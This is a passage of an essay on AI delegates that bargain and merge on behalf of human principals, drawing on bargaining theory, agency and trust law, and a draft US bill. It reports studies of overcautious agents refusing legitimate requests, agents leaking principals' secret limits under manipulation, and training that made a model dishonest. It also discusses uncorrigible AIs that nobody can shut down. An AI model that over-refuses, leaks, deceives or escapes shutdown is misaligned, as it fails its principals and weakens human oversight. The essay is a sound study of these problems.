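| (75, 75) | 35 | 35 | **1,225** |
| (60, 85) | 20 | 45 | 900 |
| (40, 90) | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The Nash solution is (75, 75). It stays the same if the contract is the fallback, since the product is then 400 for (75, 75) and 150 for (60, 85), and the two extreme outcomes leave someone below 55. Tripling Ana's utilities would triple every product and leave the Nash solution unchanged, but it would change which outcome a joint agent with equal weights would choose. The delegates would therefore do better to bargain over outcomes first and then set weights that produce the agreed outcome.

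Now suppose Ben's delegate proposes a weight of 0.3 for Ana and her delegate accepts. The joint agent picks (60, 85). Both people do better than under the contract, so the merger is a Pareto improvement, but any weight between 0.4 and 0.7 would have given Ana 75, which is 15 more than she gets. Ben would still have gained 20 over the contract, so he had good reason to agree to such a weight. In this example, Ana's delegate looks much like the salesman in *Haymes*, who found a better price than the existing offer but may have given up an even better one.

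Her delegate could reply that hard bargaining sometimes loses the deal. If it rejects (60, 85) and holds out for 75, Ben may walk away. If that sends them both back to the hearings, where Ana gets 40, holding out is worthwhile only if the chance of collapse is below 3 in 7, or about 43%. If the contract is still available, she can accept a risk of up to 75%. A delegate with good evidence of a 50% risk and no contract to fall back on would be right to take the 60.

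The best terms are also hard to identify, because people who study bargaining don't agree on a single fair point. Ana could even do better than 75, since a coin toss between (90, 40) and (75, 75) would give her 82.5 on average. Ben would average 57.5, which is still more than he gets from the contract. Her delegate might push for that toss and Ben's for (60, 85). Nash's rule gives a point between them by treating the two sides symmetrically, but a loyal agent is supposed to favor its principal.

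The answer also depends on the fallback. If Ben were likely to win the hearings, he might expect 70 without a deal, while Ana could still expect only 40. The products would then be 175 for (75, 75) and 300 for (60, 85), so Nash's rule would select (60, 85) from the listed outcomes. Ben's delegate therefore has a reason to exaggerate his chances at the hearings, and Ana's delegate has a duty to check what it says about them.

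For these reasons a court or auditor would learn more from how the delegate bargained than from how far Ana fell below 75. If the delegate estimated Ben's fallback, made a counter-offer and kept Ana's limit secret, falling short is no breach. Otherwise, *Kelly* suggests how to measure her loss. The Privy Council said the most Kelly could have claimed was the value of his lost chance to negotiate a higher price, and he had no evidence that the Perots would have paid more. If Ana's delegate had a 60% chance of raising her from 60 to 75 by making a counter-offer, and ran no risk of losing the deal, her loss was 0.6 × 15 = 9.

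### Language models under pressure

Language models sometimes make the salesman's mistake. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to ask $15,000 for a used car, accept no less than $12,000, and reveal neither this minimum nor the owner's eagerness to sell. When the buyer asks for the lowest price, the agent names $12,000. The buyer then makes a final offer of $11,500 in cash. The agent accepts and adds that the owner seems keen to sell.

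They tested 13 models on conversations of this kind, in which another language model probed for secrets, flattered the agent or invented deadlines. Other conversations tested whether the agent would carry out harmless requests from its own principal. Two other models judged whether the agent had let its principal down. Each model was tested on the 36 main scenarios under three sets of instructions. Nine models failed on average in at most 19.5% of these runs. Three others failed in 54% to 75%, including OpenAI's GPT-5 at 71%.

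The high scores came mostly from models refusing too much. The three worst models failed to do something legitimate in 67% of runs and leaked a secret in 3%. The nine better models refused wrongly in 14% and leaked in 12%. On new scenarios, written after the researchers had finished training their own models, the nine better models leaked in 18% of runs and gave away a private limit in 9%.

A principal whose limit leaks to the other side could get a worse deal in a merger. If Ben's delegate learned that Ana would accept anything above 55, it could offer her a weight of 0.21, which gives her 60, and refuse to go higher.

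To make the models more loyal, Li and Shi told them to treat the other side as an unverified stranger and to keep offers well inside the principal's limits. This cut Qwen3-32B's failure rate from 25% to 12%, but made the over-cautious models refuse even more. Training smaller models to behave like a well-instructed one didn't remove the trade-off between leaking and refusing. A delegate that refuses to discuss its principal's priorities would also struggle to discover (75, 75), because the two sides can find that outcome only if each reveals something about what it values.

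The experiment's opponents were language models rather than people, it used only 75 scenarios, and its scoring did not measure how good a deal the agent got. Li works at Pine AI, a company that sells agents for disputes such as bill negotiations. The result is reasonable evidence that some models have kept secrets badly under pressure, but it provides little evidence about whether a delegate would win its principal a fair weight.

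Training an agent to bargain harder may also make it less honest. Li and Shi cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, which describes how training the previous model in business skills and resistance to hostile agents unintentionally contributed to dishonest behaviour. Anthropic dropped that training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating good deals. Ana needs a delegate that is honest with her and still bargains hard with Ben, and this episode suggests developers can't yet count on getting both.

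### Delegates of unequal power

*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, concerns the risk that people slowly lose influence as AI takes over more of the work that states and companies once needed them for. Kulveit doubts that loyal delegates would be enough to prevent this, even if they worked as intended. He argues that if individuals get AI representatives, companies and governments will get them too, and whoever spends more on computing will have the stronger one. A person can sometimes outwit a large company today because the company also relies on human brains, but Kulveit expects a cheap personal model to lose to a company's best model running at full strength.

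Economists represent unequal bargaining strength by raising the gains in Nash's product to different powers:

N(x) = (A(x) − 40)^p × (B(x) − 40)^(1 − p)

Here p is Ana's share of the bargaining strength. With p = 0.5, the rule gives the same outcome as before. With p = 0.25, (75, 75) scores 35 and (60, 85) scores about 36.7, so Ana gets 60 instead of 75 because her delegate is weaker, even though the delegate is entirely loyal to her and her fallback hasn't changed.

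It is unknown how much a better model would strengthen a party's bargaining position. Kulveit himself calls the question unclear and wants a theory of bargaining between agents of different ability. His research group tried to study it by having AIs negotiate in experiments, but cut the work to almost nothing for lack of funding. A stronger model might gain little when the facts are simple and both sides can see them. It would probably gain more in a dispute like Ana's, where the delegates must guess each other's fallback and predict thousands of later decisions.

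Kulveit still thinks personal representatives help somewhat, but he also wants public institutions that protect people's influence. One commenter proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful AI and have these AIs debate under fixed rules, like a very large parliament. Another replied that personal AIs with shared values might coordinate better than human negotiators do, which would reduce the advantage of large companies.

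Merging is one way to coordinate. If Ben were a port company, Ana's delegate could merge with the delegates of five hundred neighbours who also wanted to save the wetland, and the joint agent could pool their budgets to pay for a stronger model. Ana would give up little, because her neighbours want nearly the same thing from the company as she does.

Merging with the port company itself would be far riskier for her. If a weak delegate overpays for a sofa, its principal loses money once, but if her delegate accepts too low a weight for her interests, she gets too little in every later decision the weight affects. She would also no longer have a delegate of her own to reopen the bargain.

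## Handing a principal's authority to another agent

Even if a delegate secures a fair weight for Ana's interests in the joint agent, it must then hand its authority over her affairs to an agent she did not choose. Lawyers call this subdelegation, and for centuries the law has by default forbidden agents to do it.

### Why a delegate may not delegate

The maxim *delegatus non potest delegare* means that someone who holds delegated power can't delegate it. A principal who picks an agent relies on that agent's judgment, skill and honesty. If a collector hires an expert to choose a painting and the expert sends his nephew to the auction instead, she ends up relying on the nephew's taste.

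The rule has exceptions for cases where this reason is weak. An agent can usually hand over work that takes no judgment, such as posting a letter. He can also appoint someone else if agents in his trade commonly do, or if he can't lawfully do the job himself. An owner who lists her house with a firm expects the firm's employees to show it. Section 3.15 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency treats all such cases as questions of authority. An agent may appoint a subagent only if he has actual or apparent authority to do so. Actual authority includes what he reasonably believes his principal wants, so he can have it even if she never mentioned subagents.

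Under the same section, the subagent also becomes the principal's agent, and the agent who appointed the subagent is responsible to the principal for what it does. When one of OpenAI's Dots passes a flight search to a subagent, the original agent is still responsible to the user for a bad booking.

A joint agent does not fit this pattern. In Dai's version of a merger, Ana's delegate no longer exists afterwards, so it can't be held responsible for anything. More importantly, a subagent like the expert's nephew uses his own judgment but is still trying to buy a painting for the same principal, the collector, whereas the joint agent also works for Ben. Ana might therefore have permitted her delegate to use helpers without permitting it to merge.

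### Prudent delegation by trustees

Trustees were once under a similar ban. They could hire people for routine tasks but had to make the important decisions themselves. Judges relaxed the ban where business practice made it unworkable. In *Speight v Gaunt* (1883), a trustee gave a stockbroker about £15,000 to buy securities, and the broker disappeared with the money. The House of Lords held that the trustee was not liable, because a prudent businessman would have used a broker in the same way.

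Trustees had to choose investments themselves for much longer, even though many were bad at it. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a 1994 model statute that Langbein helped to draft, reversed the rule. Under § 9, a trustee may delegate any investment or management function that a prudent trustee with comparable skills could properly delegate. The trustee must use reasonable care, skill and caution in choosing the agent, setting the terms, and periodically reviewing the agent's work. A trustee who does so is not liable for the agent's decisions.

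Ana's delegate could choose carefully by checking the joint agent's goal before the handover, and it could set careful terms by insisting on a minimum outcome for Ana. But someone has to review the joint agent's work afterwards. Each delegate could leave a small part of itself running to do this, so that Ana would have an auditor that worked only for her.

Under the official comment to § 9, a trustee also could not prudently accept a contract clause that left the trust with no remedy for reckless mismanagement. If a joint agent came with the liability caps that Greenwood found in consumer terms, a delegate held to the trustee's standard should hesitate to hand over Ana's budget, even if the joint agent gave her a good weight.

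A merger changes both who makes the decisions and whose interests count. Section 9 lets a trustee change only who makes the decisions, and the trustee's duty of loyalty still determines whose interests count. A fund manager may have hundreds of clients, but he manages a trust's money for that trust's benefit.

### When the work passes on but the responsibility stays

The law sometimes imposes a non-delegable duty, which means a person can hand over the work but remains responsible for it. In July 2000, ten-year-old Annie Woodland suffered a serious brain injury in a school swimming lesson in Essex, which the council responsible for her school had left to a contractor. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that the council would be liable if the people running the lesson had been negligent, even though it did not employ them. Lord Sumption stressed that a pupil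 is vulnerable, is in the school's charge, and has no control over whether the school performs its duty itself or through others.

A principal also depends on a provider whose arrangements she can't control. If her provider's duty to her were non-delegable, she could hold that provider liable for a joint agent that Ben's provider ran, and would not have to recover her money from the joint agent's pool. The analogy is imperfect, because *Woodland* concerned a child's physical safety and Lord Sumption did not want courts to extend such duties freely.

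What the provider had promised would also matter. The joint agent could keep a promise of careful work, but it would break a promise to serve only Ana whenever it gave up something of hers for Ben. If the provider had promised to serve only Ana, it would need her consent both to change that duty and to let another agent perform it.

### The AI AGENT Act

A bill in Congress directly addresses subdelegation by AI agents. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released a draft of the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026*, or AI AGENT Act, on 29 June 2026 and introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July. The U.S. Senate record shows that it was referred to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It was still pending there when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine analysed it.

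The draft would let people send an AI agent of their choice to use large online platforms on their behalf. It defines these as platforms with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. The agents would owe their users what the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* calls "fiduciary-like legal obligations". Three provisions in § 3(g) of the June draft bear on mergers:

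- An agent may not transfer "any authority granted by a user" without the user's "express, specific, and revocable authorization".
- The recipient must be subject to the same duties "to the same extent" as the original agent.
- Nobody may waive, limit or modify these duties by contract, by terms of service or "by any form of user consent".

Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the duties in the introduced bill are also non-waivable, but its summary does not mention the limit on transfers.

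Warner's draft bill is mainly about shopping, banking and social media, not wetlands. But once Ana has authorised an agent to deal with a large platform, the bill restricts transfers of "any authority" she has given that agent. Read literally, that includes the agent's authority to bargain with Ben. A court might read the words more narrowly, given the bill's subject.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce the duties, counting each affected user as a separate violation when it set a fine. It could also remove a provider from the register for a pattern of violations. The provider would have to take reasonable measures to make its agents comply. That duty is weaker than the non-delegable duty in *Woodland*, because a provider that had taken reasonable measures might bear no responsibility for a single bad merger. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill doesn't settle when an agent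 can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when the agent acts without authority.

### Whether a merger is a transfer

If both delegates hand everything to a third AI, the transfer of authority is obvious. Dai also described AIs that rewrite themselves to share one combined goal. In that case, Ana's delegate would keep its name, memory and passwords and would transfer no authority, but it would begin to count Ben's interests as well as hers. A provider could make the same change to millions of users' delegates with a software update.

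The draft's limit on transfers might not cover such a rewrite, but another clause would. It bars an agent from managing its user's affairs in a way that is inconsistent with her "directions or reasonable expectations", and Ana reasonably expects her own delegate not to work for Ben. That clause better fits the reason behind the old maxim, because Ana relied on how the agent makes decisions.

The draft may have a second gap when one provider runs both delegates. It prohibits transfers to "any other entity, agent, or artificial intelligence system operated by another entity". If "operated by another entity" applies only to AI systems, a joint agent counts as another agent and Ana must authorise the transfer. If it applies to the whole list, the provider could merge its own customers' delegates without triggering the clause.

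The summary from Warner's office supports the stricter reading. It says that agents may not transfer any authority without consent, and it makes no exception for transfers within one company. But on that reading, a Dot might need specific permission for every sub-agent it used. Congress could avoid this problem by exempting sub-agents that serve only the same user. The flight search could then go ahead without asking Ana again, while a merger with Ben would need her authorisation, whoever ran it.

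### The same duties to both principals

A joint agent could owe formal duties to both Ana and Ben. The draft does not limit an agent to one user, and its definition of a provider treats people who run an agent only for themselves as a special case. It is less clear whether the joint agent could perform those duties for both of them.

It would easily comply with the ban on benefiting itself at the user's expense. When the joint agent picks (60, 85) over (75, 75), Ben benefits, and the draft has no separate rule against favouring one user over another. Ana would have to rely on the clause about her expectations, or on the one forbidding conduct that "will result in any reasonably foreseeable harm to the user".

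Whether an outcome harms Ana depends on the baseline. Compared with the contract, an outcome of 60 wouldn't harm her, but the shipping company's offer would. Her consent can't waive the duty, so without a floor to rule out such offers, the joint agent could break the rule even though she had agreed to its weights.

This protects Ana from a bad deal but may also deny her a good one. She and Ben would both prefer a coin toss between (90, 40) and (40, 90) to their contract. If a foreseeable chance of getting 40 counts as harm, no agent could accept that toss for her, however well she understood it, or even buy shares for her. The draft's words "will result in" suggest something more certain than a risk, so the FTC could probably permit a fair gamble.

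The duty to keep records can also conflict with the duty to protect privacy. An agent must keep real-time records of what it does for its user and show them to her on request, but it must also reasonably safeguard the privacy of each user's data. If Ana asks to see what the joint agent did about the harbour, the record may reveal how badly Ben needs deep water. Clients who share a lawyer can agree to keep some secrets from each other, but under the draft Ana and Ben cannot limit either duty by agreement. The joint agent could show Ana its actions and leave out its reasons, since the duty to keep records covers only "actions taken on the user's behalf". She would then find it harder to tell whether it had treated her fairly.

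Neighbours who merge their delegates only to buy electricity would face few of these problems, and a record of their purchases would reveal little sensitive information.

A joint agent may not follow its legal duties, even if they are the right ones. Ellen Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, says it is a very hard technical problem to keep agents faithful and to check that they have stayed so. She doubts that even cooperative providers can fully control what their agents do. Senator Warner's draft bill would let independent bodies certify agents, and certification would create a presumption of compliance. For a joint agent, a certifier would have to test whether it kept to the agreed weights on its principals' interests, which is harder than testing whether it sells a user's data.

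### Revoking authority over pooled assets

An ordinary principal can nearly always revoke her agent's authority, even if she has promised not to. She may owe damages for breaking the promise, but the agent has to stop. Revocation applies only to the future, so she can't get her car back by dismissing a friend who has already sold it for her.

The same distinction helps with a merger. Suppose Ana and Ben each put $100,000 into a joint budget, and the joint agent has spent $150,000 on an embankment when Ana revokes her authorisation. The agent can return her half of the remaining $50,000 and stop using her accounts. Her authorisation was revocable in the ordinary sense, even though the agent can't undo the embankment. The draft would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology identify or develop standards for revoking an agent's authority in real time. Revocation under such standards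 could cut off the joint agent's access within seconds, but it would not divide the embankment between Ana and Ben.

Ben will want protection if Ana can leave whenever she likes. They could pay into the budget in stages, so that neither has much at risk at any time, or agree that whoever leaves must compensate the other for wasted spending. But a very large exit payment would leave Ana free to revoke only in theory.

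American law recognises some powers that the person who granted them can't revoke. A borrower may give a lender the power to sell the borrower's car if the loan isn't repaid, and the borrower can't cancel that power just before defaulting. The Restatement calls this a power given as security. The lender holds it for his own protection, so in this respect he is not the borrower's agent and need not be loyal to the borrower.

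Ana could similarly give the joint agent an irrevocable power over her share of the budget to secure her promises to Ben. But that power would exist for Ben's benefit, so calling the joint agent her loyal agent when it used the power would be misleading. The draft also seems to forbid the arrangement, since it allows a transfer only on a revocable authorisation. If a merger depends on Ana being unable to leave, a contract secured on specific property would at least let her see what she had given up.

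### Merging with an AI that nobody can shut down

Dai raised a technical version of this problem in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. Some safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can shut down or change both the AI and any successors or sub-agents it creates. Dai thought such an AI seemingly couldn't merge with one that wasn't corrigible, or was corrigible in a different way.

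He did not explain why, but the example of Ana and Ben shows the reason. If Ana can change the joint agent's goals, she can tell it to protect the whole wetland and spend Ben's money doing so. An AI acting for Ben would refuse to merge on those terms. If Ben's AI accepted only a joint agent that nobody could change, Ana would lose control over the agent that replaced her delegate.

Two ordinary delegates can have this problem too, since Ana controls one and Ben the other. The delegates could require both principals' agreement to shut down the joint agent. But Ben would have little reason to agree to a shutdown just before the harbour went ahead, so Ana could not in practice revoke her authorisation. The delegates could instead let an arbitrator stop the joint agent if it violated the floor or malfunctioned, which would protect Ana from errors but not from a bargain she regretted.

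A better arrangement might let either principal stop the joint agent but let neither redirect it. Ana could end the merger and take back what was left of her share, but she could not use Ben's money against him. Either could still threaten to stop the agent, just as either could threaten to leave. If the joint agent is about to choose (60, 85) and stopping it would return both to 40, Ana would lose 20 points and Ben 45 if either carried out the threat.

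Dai worried about competition. If AIs that nobody can shut down merge freely with each other, corrigible ones may lose business to them, and developers will be tempted to give up control. He presented the point as tentative and asked whether his readers agreed. Without merging, Ana's delegate could still sign contracts with almost anyone. Ana would lose the 20 points that a merger might add, but she could lose more from a mistake in an agent she can't stop.

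### Coordination without a merger

Delegates could also coordinate without passing authority to anyone. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) presents a protocol for agents that answer to separate people. The researchers point out that A2A, a widely used protocol for passing tasks between agents, assumes that one person or organisation is in charge of them all. Under MPAC, each agent announces what it plans to do before it acts. A coordinating program looks for overlaps and reports any conflict to the agents involved, who then state their positions. If they can't agree, the dispute can go to an arbiter, and a person must be able to step in. If nobody resolves it in time, the program blocks new changes to whatever is in dispute.

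Every action remains traceable to one principal, so the protocol does not automatically combine records that diverge after a breakdown. An agent can leave and withdraw its plans, and it can also let another agent take over a plan. If an agent crashes, another may take over its plan with approval. The AI AGENT Act draft would presumably require Ana's specific authorisation before Ben's delegate could take over one of her plans.

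Qian and colleagues tried the protocol on several tasks, using agents that ran on Anthropic's Claude. In one, agents for a father, a mother and a child planned a five-day trip. The father's agent proposed camping on the second and third days, and the mother's proposed a boutique inn on the second. The agents agreed on the inn for the second night and camping for the third. In another task, three agents reviewed connected parts of a program in 27 seconds, compared with 132 seconds when they worked one after another with a person relaying messages. The researchers ran this comparison once, and much of the time saved came from having the agents work at the same time.

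These were friendly disputes between copies of the same model, so they give little evidence of how well the protocol would handle a dispute between Ana and Ben. The protocol would at least let both keep their own delegates. Ana's delegate could announce a plan to register the wetland as a reserve, and Ben's could announce a plan to apply for a harbour permit. The coordinating program would flag the overlap before either Ana or Ben had paid for lawyers. If the talks then stalled, a block on new changes would suit Ana, who wants the land left alone, and Ben would push for an arbiter.

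The protocol gives the delegates no reason to reveal what a joint agent would know, so they might end up with something like the contract worth 55 to each. An arbiter who saw both sides' secrets might find the one worth 75 to each. In one of the tests, the arbiter was a Claude model. If the same AI arbiter settled every dispute between Ana and Ben, it would be doing much of a joint agent's work. But Ana's delegate could still argue her case before each ruling, and she would still have it if she decided to leave.

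## Consent given in advance

Ana may not want her delegate to interrupt her every time a merger becomes possible. She could instead authorise future mergers on the day she gets the delegate, before anyone knows who else will take part or what the joint agent will have to decide. Lawyers have rules for this kind of consent, and doctors have worked with it for decades.

### A specified type of act

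The American Law Institute's Restatement requires good faith and full disclosure, and it also limits how broad a principal's consent to disloyal conduct can be. Under § 8.06(1)(b), she must consent either to a specific act or to a specified type of act that one could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the agency. Suppose the man who buys widgets has a warehouse full of his own. His principal can agree in January that he may fill her monthly orders from his stock at the market price. That agreement would not cover a later sale of his van to her, and an agreement to "whatever deals he likes" would be too broad to be valid.

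Deborah DeMott, who was the Restatement's Reporter, explains in *Ratification* that a principal may consent in general terms to everything an agent does on her behalf, but that consent to disloyal conduct must at least specify the type of transaction. If Ana told her delegate to manage her affairs as it thought best, it could haggle, hire helpers and sign contracts, but under the rule for human agents it could not merge her interests into a joint agent.

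The instruction "Merge with my neighbours' delegates to buy electricity" specifies a type of act, but "Merge whenever it helps me" is too general to do so. For Ana's advance consent to cover a merger with Ben, she would have to authorise mergers with people who want to build on the wetland, and a court would ask whether she could have expected such mergers in the ordinary course. A provider could influence the court's answer by making mergers routine.

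The same limit applies to the joint agent's later actions. Ana could hardly have expected the shipping company's offer when she agreed to the weights, so the joint agent would have to ask her about it, even though the formula she accepted already gives an answer.

Her consent can also lapse without her doing anything. Under § 3.09, an agent's authority ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer agree. If Ana authorised a merger because she expected to lose at the hearings, and the government then protected the wetland by law, her delegate should treat the authorisation as ended. A delegate that reads the planning notices every day could not claim, as a human agent might, that it hadn't heard the news.

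A delegate might also merge first and seek approval afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. According to DeMott, the principal must know all the material facts and approve something specific. In a Colorado case she describes, *Siener v. Zeff* (2008), a lawyer settled his injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission and ran off with the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund run by the state bar. The other driver's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by doing so, but the court would not accept this without further investigation, since nothing the client had signed for the fund mentioned ratification.

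Late approval is also unfair to the other side because, as with a beneficiary's right to cancel, Ana could wait to see how the merger turned out before deciding.

### Powers that a general grant leaves out

Suppose an elderly man signs a power of attorney that lets his niece do anything he could do himself. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, she may pay his bills and sell his shares, but she may not give his money away. In the version that Michigan adopted, the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023), she needs an express grant or a court order for a list of acts that includes:

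- creating, changing or ending a trust during his lifetime;
- making a gift;
- changing who will receive an asset when he dies;
- passing her authority to someone else.

These acts put his property and his plans for his heirs at particular risk, so the drafters did not want anyone to read a general grant of authority as permitting them. On the Act's optional form, he initials each such power separately, under a warning about how much he could lose. If he lets his niece make gifts, a default cap still limits how much she can give to any one person.

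A merger would combine several of these acts. Ana's delegate would pass on its authority, put her money into a pool that another agent runs, and accept that this agent will sometimes make her worse off to benefit Ben, which is much like making a gift. A legislature could therefore add mergers to the list and cap her loss from any one merger. But her initials, like a tap on a phone, would not prove that she understood the risk.

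### Waivers of future conflicts

Large law firms often ask new clients to accept future conflicts of interest. In *Galderma Laboratories, L.P. v. Actavis Mid Atlantic LLC* (2013), the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas upheld a very general waiver of this kind. Galderma, a skincare company with yearly sales of 1.4 billion euros, had hired the firm Vinson & Elkins in 2003 for advice on employee benefits. The engagement letter let the firm represent Galderma's opponents, even in litigation, unless the matter was substantially related to its work for Galderma or the firm could probably use Galderma's confidential information against it. In 2012 Galderma sued the drug company Actavis, and Vinson & Elkins defended Actavis without telling Galderma. When Galderma objected, the firm stopped representing Galderma and continued to defend Actavis.

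The judge first considered whether the letter could inform any client. It described what the firm would be free to do, warned that the firm might act directly against Galderma, and pointed out that Galderma could hire someone else. He then considered whether it had informed this client. Galderma was involved in about a dozen lawsuits and regularly hired large firms. Its general counsel, a lawyer for more than 20 years, had signed the letter. He later said he had never meant to agree to the firm representing a maker of generic drugs, but the test was what a reasonable client in his position would have understood.

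A federal court in New Jersey had rejected similar wording in 2008 because the lawyers had not mentioned generic drug companies or patent disputes. The Texas judge thought such detail was helpful but not always necessary. But he accepted that an open-ended waiver would probably fail for the vast majority of clients, who could not work out the risks from its wording.

Ana belongs to that majority. She has no legal department and may never have signed such a waiver before. Vinson & Elkins had also promised to stay out of related matters, whereas a merger puts one agent on both sides of the dispute it is handling for her. So *Galderma* only weakly supports a merger clause in a provider's consumer terms, even a clearly written one.

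In *Sheppard, Mullin, Richter & Hampton, LLP v. J-M Manufacturing Company, Inc.* (2018), the Supreme Court of California considered a conflict that already existed when the client signed a waiver. J-M made plastic pipes, and a whistleblower had accused it of misrepresenting their strength to about 200 public bodies. J-M hired Sheppard Mullin in March 2010. The firm's conflict check had found that one of those bodies, a South Tahoe water utility, was a client it occasionally advised on employment matters. J-M signed a waiver covering current and future conflicts, but the firm didn't tell J-M that the utility was a client. The firm did about 10,000 hours of work for J-M and, over the following year, about 12 for the utility.

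A federal court disqualified the firm in 2011, and the firm and J-M then went to arbitration over J-M's unpaid bills. The arbitrators found that the conflict had not harmed J-M and awarded the firm more than $1.3 million. The Supreme Court of California held that the waiver was invalid and the whole engagement agreement unenforceable, though the firm might still recover something for the value of its work. Clients can't see a firm's list of other clients, and the court thought they should not have to investigate their own lawyers. The court did not decide whether a blanket waiver could cover conflicts that arose later.

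Suppose that when Ana signs up with her provider, Ben is already a customer and his delegate is preparing a harbour application. If the provider owed Ana a lawyer's duty, a clause allowing mergers "with other customers, now or in future" would not cover Ben unless the provider told her about him. The provider might say it did not know about the conflict, but it could search its customers' files for conflicts much faster than a law firm could. However, Ben may not want anyone to go through his plans to warn a stranger.

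### Agreeing to follow a vote

People sometimes know the formula for making a decision without knowing what the result will be. In 2002, 154 franchisees of the tax preparation company Jackson Hewitt wanted to sue it over rebates it had stopped paying. Their franchise agreements prohibited class actions, so they all hired one lawyer, Eric Karp, and agreed that a weighted majority could accept a settlement for everyone. Each franchisee had one vote for every refund loan it had arranged that tax season, and its share of the proceeds followed a fixed formula. They could all consult other lawyers before signing.

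A majority approved a settlement in 2003, but 18 companies had not signed when the case reached the trial court. One of them, The Tax Authority, appealed. Wallace (2006), in *The Tax Authority, Inc. v. Jackson Hewitt, Inc.*, wrote for a unanimous New Jersey Supreme Court that a lawyer may not obtain clients' consent in advance to a majority's decision on a joint settlement. Each client must agree to the settlement after learning its terms.

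The court nevertheless enforced this settlement because the question was new in New Jersey and Jackson Hewitt had already paid the others. The Tax Authority's owner had also sat on the committee that negotiated the deal and had signed the agreement in principle. Wallace referred the argument for a more flexible rule to a commission on legal ethics.

The decision makes a merger harder to justify because the companies knew more than Ana would. They knew how much each vote counted and that they were voting about one lawsuit. Ana would know her weight, but it could change with every forecast, and the joint agent's later decisions could concern almost anything.

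The case for a flexible rule is that it can prevent holdouts. Suppose a defendant offers 154 claimants $100,000 each, on condition that everyone accepts. One refuses to sign unless the others give him an extra $1 million. That would cost each of them about $6,500, so they would do better to pay him than to lose the deal. But any of the others could make the same threat, and the settlement might collapse. All 154 might therefore prefer to give up their vetoes before anyone knows who will want to use one.

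In § 3.17 of its *Principles of the Law of Aggregate Litigation* (2010), the American Law Institute proposed letting claimants agree in writing, before any settlement offer arrives, to accept the decision of a substantial majority. Their lawyer must explain that they could keep their individual vetoes instead, and may not drop an existing client just for refusing to give up that veto. The clients must hold the power to approve a settlement themselves and can't assign it to the lawyer. If a settlement treats different categories of claimants very differently, each category votes separately.

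This would suit the five hundred neighbours who want to save the wetland. They could agree in advance that a large majority may accept an offer from the port company. It would not help Ana merge with Ben, because they would be separate categories, each with a veto. § 3.17 also does not let the lawyer decide on the clients' behalf, as a joint agent does.

### Living wills

In a living will, a person states which medical treatments she would want if she could no longer decide. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended the authority of such documents in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he had known. She turned the pages of mystery novels without following the plot, painted the same picture repeatedly, and loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. Dworkin imagined that years earlier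 she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. Suppose she then catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

Dworkin thought respect for Margo's autonomy required doctors to withhold the antibiotics. He distinguished people's experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from their critical interests in what kind of life they lead as a whole. In his view, autonomy lets a person shape her life by her own values. Margo can no longer do that, so she can't replace her earlier decision, and it still stands. Dworkin called this precedent autonomy. He allowed that there might be other good reasons to treat her, but said treatment would still violate her autonomy.

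Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that many people live from day to day without a plan for their whole life, and that Margo has an interest in continuing a life she enjoys. When Margo signed, she didn't know what dementia would be like for her, and she may have imagined only misery. Nobody had to check that she understood what she was refusing, as a doctor would before an operation. Some philosophers would add that Margo's mind has changed so much that an earlier person is deciding for a later one.

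On Dworkin's argument, a provider could not hold Ana to an old authorisation, because she can still make decisions. If she changes her mind, her new decision has at least as good a claim to be autonomous as the old one. But his view helps explain why her promise to her father could bind a joint agent if she lost her memory. Protecting the wetland is a critical interest, and she would still have that interest even if she stopped thinking about it. Dresser would ask whether selling the land could then pay for a better life for her.

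Angela Fagerlin and Carl Schneider raised more practical doubts in *Enough: The Failure of the Living Will* (2004). For a living will to work, someone has to write one, know what she will want, and express it clearly. Then the document has to reach the hospital, and the staff have to follow it. Fagerlin and Schneider put the share of Americans with a living will at about 18%. In one study they cited, only 16% of patients with a directive had it in their hospital chart. A delegate would not lose the form, but it could not fix a badly thought-out instruction.

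The wording of a choice can by itself change the instructions people give in advance. In *The Influence of Treatment Descriptions on Advance Medical Directive Decisions* (1992), Malloy and colleagues described the same treatments to 201 elderly people in different ways. They accepted treatment 12% of the time when the description was negative, 18% when it used the language of an existing directive, and 30% when it was positive. About 77% changed their minds at least once.

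Preferences also change over time. Fagerlin and Schneider reported that almost a third of preferences about life-sustaining treatment changed within two years. A later review by Auriemma and colleagues, *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (2014), found more stability. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Seriously ill people changed their minds less than healthy older adults did, and decisions to refuse treatment were more stable than decisions to accept it.

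A 70% chance that a preference will last is reassuring for one decision but less so for many. If Ana had ten such preferences and they changed independently, the chance that all ten would last would be about 3%. Real preferences tend to change together, so this exaggerates the problem, but a joint agent would rely on far more than ten. If the review's other findings carry over to mergers, Ana's refusals are more likely to last than her permissions, and her choices will be more reliable when the decision is near.

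Living wills have had some success. In *Advance Directives and Outcomes of Surrogate Decision Making before Death*, Silveira, Kim and Langa (2010) studied older Americans who had died. Among those with living wills, 83% of those who had asked for limited care received it, and 97% of those who had asked for comfort care received that. These are simple requests that families and doctors might have followed anyway. Fagerlin and Schneider themselves preferred a power of attorney, which names a person to decide when the time comes, though relatives often guess wrong about what a patient wants. Ana already has something similar, a delegate that works only for her, and a merger would take it away.

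### Choices that change the chooser

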